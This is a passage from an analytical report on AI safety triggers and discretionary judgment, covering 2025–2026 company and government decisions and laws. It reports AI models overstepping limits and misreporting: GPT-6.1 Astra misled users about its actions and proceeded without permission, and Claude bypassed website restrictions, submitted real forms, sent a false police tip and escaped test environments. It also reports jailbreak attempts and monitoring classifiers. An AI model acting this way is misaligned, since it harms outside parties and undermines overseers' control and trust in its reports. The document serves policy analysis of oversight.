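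The firmest requirement is outside review, but it applies only if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The November determination was about expected progress and named no model. On a strict reading, Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold as a company without having a model that triggers the review. The trust could still ask for a review. The next risk report was due by mid-February 2027.

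The promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model that it will imminently develop, so the determination might meet that condition, depending on how soon Anthropic expects the future models. But the promise also requires clear evidence of a lead, and there is no public sign that Anthropic has it, so on the public evidence the promise didn't apply. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. A company with a secure lead would be unlikely to describe its position that way.

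In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. By December 2, Anthropic hadn't revised the policy. It did delay training its next model, but its chief executive has presented its recent steps as voluntary, during a wider debate about slowing AI progress.

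### Did the trigger work?

The case for the trigger rests on the word "expect", which let Anthropic act before a doubling was observed. As Anthropic explained to investors, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is finished and the company may be using the resulting models to build the next ones. Waiting for proof would repeat the mistake of US bank regulators, whose trigger depended on capital that fell only after loans had gone bad. A rule that required an observed doubling might also have left Anthropic and METR arguing over a figure of 1.97, just short of double. The company declared the threshold met while its newest released model was, in its view, still below it.

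But the policy already included the word "expect" in August, when Anthropic privately thought it plausible that the acceleration exceeded 2. It could have declared the threshold met then, but it had reasonable grounds for waiting, since its central estimate was lower and newer models later strengthened the evidence. Still, the wording permits an early declaration without requiring one, so somebody has to decide when a forecast is good enough. A forecast that the company makes and then redacts is also harder for outsiders to challenge than a test score.

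Critics of the trigger can point out that the declaration led to no required delay, no new safeguard with a deadline and no clearly compulsory review. Stronger consequences would have been expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion. Mowshowitz describes automating AI research as the core of Anthropic's business plan, so the trigger detects something the company is working hard to achieve.

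These two readings are compatible, and one may help explain the other. Karnofsky argued that painful consequences put pressure on staff not to declare a threshold met. Here the consequences were mild, and Anthropic made the declaration on uncertain evidence, which is what Karnofsky would predict. But this is only one case, and the share sale is another possible explanation. Companies can be liable for misleading investors, so Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose what it expected, whatever its safety policy required.

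## How have AI companies and governments responded when they relied on judgment?

The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026 required very little of the company. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had withheld a model from the public even though no threshold required it to, and OpenAI did something similar in September. Companies and governments seem to have been less careful in other decisions they left to judgment.

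### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, the day the company published version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that early signs of its ability worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour safety review before wide internal use, the first time it had done so. In later tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help. It also solved all 35 problems Anthropic gave it from a public set of hacking exercises, on each of ten attempts.

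On April 7, six weeks after staff began using Mythos, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the general public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organizations would get it instead, so that they could find weaknesses in their own products before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing. A footnote in the model's system card says that the decision "does not stem from" the Responsible Scaling Policy.

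OpenAI's framework did have thresholds for hacking. Under its "High" threshold, the release would probably have looked much the same, with safeguards and restricted access. Fortune (2026) describes the "Critical" level as the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws without human help. That rating would have made more difference because its requirements begin before release, so a trigger like it could have applied during the six weeks when Anthropic's staff were already using the model.

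It isn't clear that Mythos Preview was that capable. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving fast. But the technology journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Skeptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index to check. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they saw results from an early version of Mythos Preview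 and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older benchmarks.

Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI found much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was better at discovering flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organizations rose to 142 percent above their 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organizations may have found more just because they were searching harder. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

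If rivals were about four months behind, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, withholding the model could give defenders a few months' head start at most. That might still be very valuable if they used the time to fix serious flaws. The harm avoided (*H*) was smaller than the total harm a hacking model could do, because attackers would soon have had a similar model anyway. The cost (*C*) was also limited, since Anthropic lost general sales for only nine weeks.

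On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Classifiers pass requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It also reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty program without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of request. The AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short period of testing.

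In April, Anthropic said it hoped to release such a model once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. It then decided for itself that the safeguards were "robust enough". A pre-committed trigger for ending the restriction, such as a set number of hours of failed attacks by outside testers, would have let others check that decision. But the trigger might also have kept Fable 5 off the market because of a partial weakness that did little harm.

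### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made two decisions about models called Astra within two months, and only one followed from a published threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, when the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the first Astra, it paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. An outsider who had read the framework could have predicted at least the general form of that response.

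On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Nobody could have predicted this decision from the framework. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing long tasks alone. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was worse in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

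OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that such models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. However, its framework has no threshold for deceiving users or exceeding instructions. If the company had followed only its public thresholds, it could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with the safeguards it had already built for hacking.

The decision came after a summer of incidents, including one in which two of OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents could have made OpenAI's staff more alert to a real danger, or made a modest decline in honesty seem worse than it was. The delay was fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. But OpenAI couldn't have been sure of that when it made the decision in September, so the short delay doesn't prove that the company expected to give up little.

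### Anthropic cuts off the live internet

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes how Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and promised better monitoring and more frequent reports, according to *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (KFBK News Radio, 2026).

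The suspension was broad but came late. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic had also received a clear warning that summer. On July 30, it announced that several models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later found that across these incidents, Claude tended to misread evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to do harm to finish a task.

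Anthropic's response concentrated on models escaping from test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that ends a task and alerts a person if a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access. This is a trigger with an automatic response, but it isn't designed for a case like the Philadelphia tip, where the danger lay in what the model did on a website, since a model with permission to browse can act there without escaping.

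If Anthropic had instead promised to suspend live internet access in all its evaluations after any confirmed harm to an outside system, that trigger would have applied by July 30, more than two months before the actual suspension. But tests without the live internet are less realistic and may miss problems that appear in ordinary use. The trigger also wouldn't have helped with the false tip until somebody noticed it.

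### Code red at Google and OpenAI

A rival's success can surprise a company as much as its own model can. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had a similar system, LaMDA, but had kept it from general use. In mid-December, Google executives told staff that a large company had to be more careful than a startup because it had more to lose from wrong answers. About a week later, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said he hadn't issued one, but the company's priorities changed.

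Google moved people from other teams to AI products and brought its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back into strategy meetings. The *Times* also described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and speed up fairness and ethics reviews of its AI. On February 6, 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. A promotional demonstration contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April, Bloomberg reported that some employees had asked Google not to launch Bard, and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found the chatbot wasn't ready.

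Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong reviews, and on December 1 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company was in a code red. According to press reports of the memo, he delayed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents, encouraged temporary transfers between teams, and set up daily calls for the people improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, but said the model had been in development for months, so the code red can't have been the main reason for the release. By mid-January, the company had announced its first tests of advertising.

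These episodes fit threat rigidity only in part. As the theory predicts, both companies centralized control, and OpenAI concentrated on its most familiar product and put newer ones aside. But Google abandoned a long habit of caution to launch a product it had been reluctant to release, which looks more like the gamble that prospect theory predicts from people who expect a loss. The newspapers Gilbert studied had also combined heavy new investment with tighter central control. None of the reports shows whether managers took in less information, a central part of threat rigidity. Putting people on the most important product can also be sensible management, so it doesn't by itself show panic.

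The companies also differed in what they had promised beforehand. Google had no capability thresholds in 2022, and its leaders could shorten its internal reviews. OpenAI's framework still applied in December 2025. The company treated GPT-5.2 as a High model for biology, so the safeguards had to be in place however urgently Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI had already built those safeguards for earlier models, so keeping them took little extra work. A code red would test the framework harder if the company had to build new safeguards before it could release a model.

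### Governments and DeepSeek

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned almost as well as OpenAI's best public model and that anyone could download. A week later, its app topped Apple's US download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Much of this could have been known earlier. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November, and in late December it had published V3, the base model for R1. The V3 technical report estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million. That figure surprised investors a month later, though the report had stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

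Governments acted quickly, mostly on privacy and security. Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek about its use of personal data on January 28 and moved to block the service on January 30. By February 4, Texas, Taiwan and Australia had barred it from government devices. South Korea stopped new downloads of the app in mid-February and allowed them again in late April, after DeepSeek changed how it handled data. These measures took little effort and were easy to reverse, but they had little to do with what made R1 surprising, because anyone could still download the model and run it without sending data to China.

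Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill on January 29 to cut off most AI trade and research cooperation with China, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Its import ban might have applied to people who downloaded a Chinese model. The bill didn't pass that year, so Congress's slowness probably prevented an overreaction.

The most expensive response was a restriction on chip exports. American export controls used performance thresholds, and Nvidia had designed a chip called the H20 to stay below them. US officials discussed restricting the H20 soon after R1 appeared, and in April the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. In July, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licenses, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these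 sales. The reversal shows how easily a government can trade away a security measure that depends on its discretion. It doesn't show that the restriction was excessive, because the United States and China were negotiating over trade at the time.

Triggers based on training computation would have missed R1. By the usual approximation, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3:

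6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Training V3 took about a third of the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, and that rule had not yet taken effect. The further training that turned V3 into R1 took far fewer. A trigger based on test results might have worked better, but it would have required a government to test the model promptly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025, eight months after the market fell. It found that they were less capable than American models, and that agents built on them were far more likely to follow malicious instructions.

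### Governments and Mythos

American officials reacted to Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about hacking, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the bank heads were already in Washington for another meeting. White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the aim was to make sure they knew about the risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). A warning like this takes little effort, so it could be justified even if the danger was unlikely.

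Ten days later, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon, but the Treasury and other agencies wanted to use Mythos, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). The White House called the meeting productive. When reporters asked President Trump about it, he said, "I have no idea" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026)).

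Britain's main public contribution was the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos Preview. The institute had been building hacking evaluations since 2023, so it did not have to invent a method first. The European Union was in a weaker position because, although its AI Act already placed duties on developers of the most capable models, the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

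In June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

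Anthropic believed the U.S. order to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models was about a jailbreak. WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company disputed whether verbal evidence of a jailbreak justified recalling models that businesses were already using. Anthropic later made both models available again.

The restriction on Fable 5 is the clearest candidate for an overreaction in the record, but there isn't enough public evidence to be sure it was one. If officials had learned of a method that removed the model's safeguards against hacking, making it unavailable for a few days might have been reasonable. But a restriction based on nationality was a strange response to a jailbreak, because Americans could use the jailbreak too. The government may have chosen it because it already had the power to impose export controls. Threat rigidity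 predicts that kind of reliance on familiar tools, and the device bans after R1 similarly followed the pattern governments had set with TikTok.

A trigger set in advance could have made the order easier to defend or challenge. For example, the government might have promised to suspend a model if an official tester showed a repeatable way around its safeguards and the company failed to fix it within 48 hours. Anthropic would have known what evidence would justify a suspension, and could have applied a narrower fix before its customers lost access. This rule would have been too slow if criminals were already using the method, so officials would still have needed an emergency power.

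### The decisions nobody announces

The companies behind Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra used their own judgment to hold back models they could have released without crossing any published threshold. Both cases are strong evidence against the idea that companies will always explain away a surprise unless a trigger stops them. A policy of acting only on thresholds would have done worse in both cases.

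But the restraint depended on who was in charge and what they wanted. Google's leaders had used the same freedom to keep LaMDA from the public, and gave up that caution within weeks of a rival's success. Outsiders also can't tell how close the decisions were. Anthropic acknowledges in the Mythos Preview system card that its assessments increasingly rest on subjective judgment, and OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra comes mainly from the executive responsible for safety. METR may provide a better check on the July incidents, because Anthropic agreed to let it see transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who could share confidential information.

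Cases in which judgment led to silence are the hardest to count. A company that withholds a model has a reason to announce it, because the decision makes the company look responsible and its model look powerful. If managers see a worrying result, persuade themselves it isn't a problem and release the model, the public usually hears nothing. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came close to being such a case. The police system had discarded it as spam, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic searched its records and disclosed what it found.

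GAO could assess how bank regulators used their discretion because it could read the files on hundreds of banks, including many that survived. Nobody outside the AI companies has comparable files, so the known cases probably make discretion look better than it has been.

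## What triggers have governments adopted or been asked to adopt?

The European Union and California already require AI companies to disclose some of their safety work, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. These duties usually depend on how much computing power a company used to train a model, how much the company earns, or whether an incident has happened, and rarely on a model's dangerous abilities alone.

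### What the laws require

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. Otherwise it must test the model, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

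California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and it allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits.

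| Law | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission within two weeks; test and secure the model; report serious incidents without undue delay | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
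| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duties similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Only the incident reports are a response to surprises, and California defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from the kinds of catastrophe the law is meant to prevent. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so a report would probably have been compulsory only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in that way. An alarming test result isn't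 an incident, so Anthropic faced no legal deadline in California when it discovered how well Mythos Preview could hack.

SB 53 deals with dangerous capabilities indirectly, by requiring a large developer's framework to explain how it sets thresholds for them and what it does about a model that reaches one. The developer chooses both the thresholds and the response, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. Companies that sign the EU's code likewise define levels of risk, partly by capability, and promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but no test score obliges it to do so.

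Two state legislatures have voted for firmer limits. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a large model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 contained a similar ban, but later amendments removed it. Even these bans would have left a lot to judgment, because "unreasonable risk" is what Kaplow calls a standard rather than a rule.

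### Why legislators chose compute and revenue

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a convenient trigger for legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check the figure against records of chip use. It also roughly tracks ability, since models trained with more compute can usually do more. Tests of ability are much less convenient. A company may not know whether its model qualifies until it has built it, the result depends on how hard the testers try, and a test can go out of date in months, while a statute may take years to amend. Revenue thresholds are meant to spare universities and start-ups the cost of compliance.

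Both measures can miss a dangerous model. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took only about a thirtieth of the computing in California's threshold. More efficient training will make this problem worse. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below even the EU's threshold. In explaining his veto, Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. And a start-up with little revenue could build a dangerous model without having to publish a safety framework.

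A compute threshold also can't distinguish a startling release from an ordinary one. A leading company can expect each new flagship model to pass the EU's threshold, so officials can't tell from that whether a particular model is unusual.

The European Commission can use discretion to make up for some of the limits of the EU's compute threshold. It can designate a model below the threshold because of its test results or number of users, and it can revise the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

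### The bill that Anthropic circulated

The main AI safety bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, mostly follows the states' approach. It would impose duties on developers that increase with their size, including independent audits, incident reports and ongoing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

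A second bill, introduced the same day, concentrates on preparing a response. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) reports that the bill followed the Hugging Face break-in. A working off switch would be useful whether a trigger or an official's judgment led to its use, much as the World Food Programme's payment lists would have been.

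In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check companies' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

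The department couldn't then block the model itself. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, which is *C* in *p* × *H* > *C*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The objection is slightly overstated, because the department would already have proved a large *H* before the court weighed these harms.

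A bigger problem is that the word "imminent" makes the trigger fire late, like the pandemic insurance that required deaths in two countries before it paid out. The draft also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop, so a government would lose in court if its evidence were as inconclusive as the evidence that led Anthropic to adopt ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Hashim points out that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.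 Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a judge would have asked for the details that Anthropic found missing from the Commerce Department's letter restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The draft protects well against that kind of overreaction, but it makes a real danger more likely to be dismissed, because officials who suspect a danger they can't yet prove would have no way to act on it.

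Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei took a different position from the draft. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as wanting the government to be able to use a well-defined administrative process to block both releases and internal training if they pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". This standard would let the government act earlier, because an unacceptable risk needn't be imminent, but somebody would have to decide what is acceptable. Amodei also now thinks federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can build on, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes that passage with approval.

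### Proposals to slow AI progress

During 2026, people inside and outside the AI companies began asking for ways to slow the whole industry, or "pace the frontier." Their proposals differ in what would start a slowdown. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls pacing conditional if it applies only when a condition is met, such as a capability threshold, and unconditional if it applies regardless. His intermediate category, quasi-conditional pacing, is discretionary, since people adjust the speed in response to what they see without having registered the conditions beforehand.

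The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) doesn't specify a trigger. Its 1,171 signatories work at frontier AI companies and include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" but didn't suggest when to use it. That vagueness probably made it easier for so many people at rival companies to sign.

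Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that the time to act had come. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He did not tie these steps to a trigger, since the essay specifies no measurement that would start or end a slowdown, and he based the case for acting now on his own reading of events.

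His November sequel proposes something closer to a trigger. Whenever a company built a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The proposal gives a precise waiting period but leaves "significantly greater" vague. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version.

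Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much such measures would delay automation. Applying the 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next main training run by six weeks would cause a delay of only two or three days, because its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate for Anthropic's postponement is slightly too low.

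The AI Futures Project's proposals mix dates, measurements and judgment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *How to pace the US frontier* in about a week. Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another would require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing to serving customers (perhaps 70 percent) and to openly published safety work (perhaps 25 percent), and the government would adjust the shares as it measured AI's capabilities. A third would limit which models companies can use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

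Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would be a maximum level of risk, enforced by outside assessors. Their example is less than 1 percent existential risk per month. This is a trigger, but a company that stayed just inside the limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11 percent (1 − 0.99¹²). The rule would also require assessors to tell 0.9 percent from 1.1 percent, which nobody can do today. Lifland and colleagues concede that subjective assessments would make the rule vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

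A later plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would cap the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable at 15 percent from January 2027, without relying on a measurement of danger. In the plan's example, a company uses 64 percent for this purpose. Companies could use the rest of their computing power to serve customers or study safety. They would regularly disclose how they use it, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI systems building better ones, by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough, and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

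The cap takes effect on a set date, so it doesn't depend on a test being right or on anyone being willing to declare a threshold met. But it burdens companies just as much if AI turns out to be less dangerous than Larsen and Dean expect. It also replaces disputes over whether a threshold has been met with disputes over which work makes AI more capable. Auditors would have to decide this, and a lot of safety research also makes AI more capable.

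In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) would let politicians decide when to slow AI down, but wants the methods ready before then. Leicht distinguishes limits on resources such as computing power, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress a company may make at a time, and would combine them in sequence. Leicht expects politicians to slow AI down soon, either because its speed alarms them or because there are more incidents. Without a careful method ready, they might simply shut a lab or ban new models. Leicht argues that preparing methods now would guard against this overreaction, which gives even people who want fast progress a reason to support it.

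Britain's proposal also leaves the timing to judgment, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham has announced no threshold at which governments would have to act. On November 30, he called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

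Amodei's November essay also supports blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The AI Futures Project prefers caps on computing for research. The group's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticizes a popular scheme in which a company must halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that its model is safe. Westover compares this to braking only when a car nears a cliff, since the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a dangerously capable model, so Westover expects auditors under commercial pressure to approve weak ones. These are good reasons to set a threshold early and distrust a company-funded verdict, but they don't show that a cap chosen today would be the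 right size in a year.

### A blueprint for legislators

In 2024, a group of AI researchers called for a blueprint of policies that governments could adopt if certain conditions were met, such as a particular model ability or a demonstrated harm. The newsletter Transformer supported the idea during the debate over SB 1047, for much the same reasons that companies had found if-then commitments attractive. The newsletter also suggested testing whether people who demanded "evidence-based" policy meant it by asking them what evidence would change their minds.

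Transformer argued that it was too early to write specific triggers into law, because nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for, how to test for them or what to do about them. It called instead for a law requiring companies to write their own commitments and keep them. California later adopted roughly that arrangement in SB 53.

Habryka, the critic of if-then commitments, doubts that legislators want conditional rules. After Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, he said he had seen no workable proposal for connecting a capability test to lawmaking, while politicians had taken up liability for AI companies and bans on new data centers. He thinks compute thresholds are the only ones that ever had much chance of becoming law. Karnofsky replied that SB 53 and the EU's code both contain significant parts of the if-then approach.

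The laws support each of them in part. Legislators have required companies to set capability thresholds, as Karnofsky says, but they haven't set any themselves, and the governors of California and New York kept the bans their legislatures passed from becoming law. The argument also predates the Hugging Face incident and the pacing letter, which made slowing AI a much more respectable subject in Washington.

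Waiting to legislate has become riskier since 2024. Transformer warned that if legislators started work only after a model crossed a dangerous line, they might need another 24 months to pass a law. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, the company would make as much progress in those 24 months as it would have made in about four years at the old rate.

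## How can a trigger leave room for judgment?

A legislature that needs two years to pass a law has good reason to prepare its response early, but it can't know exactly what it will be responding to. A company writing its own policy has the same problem. Whoever designs a trigger has to choose what to fix in advance and what to leave to later judgment, and most choices that prevent one failure make another more likely.

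### What to measure

The most direct trigger would measure risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organization will accept. Other industries already use such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

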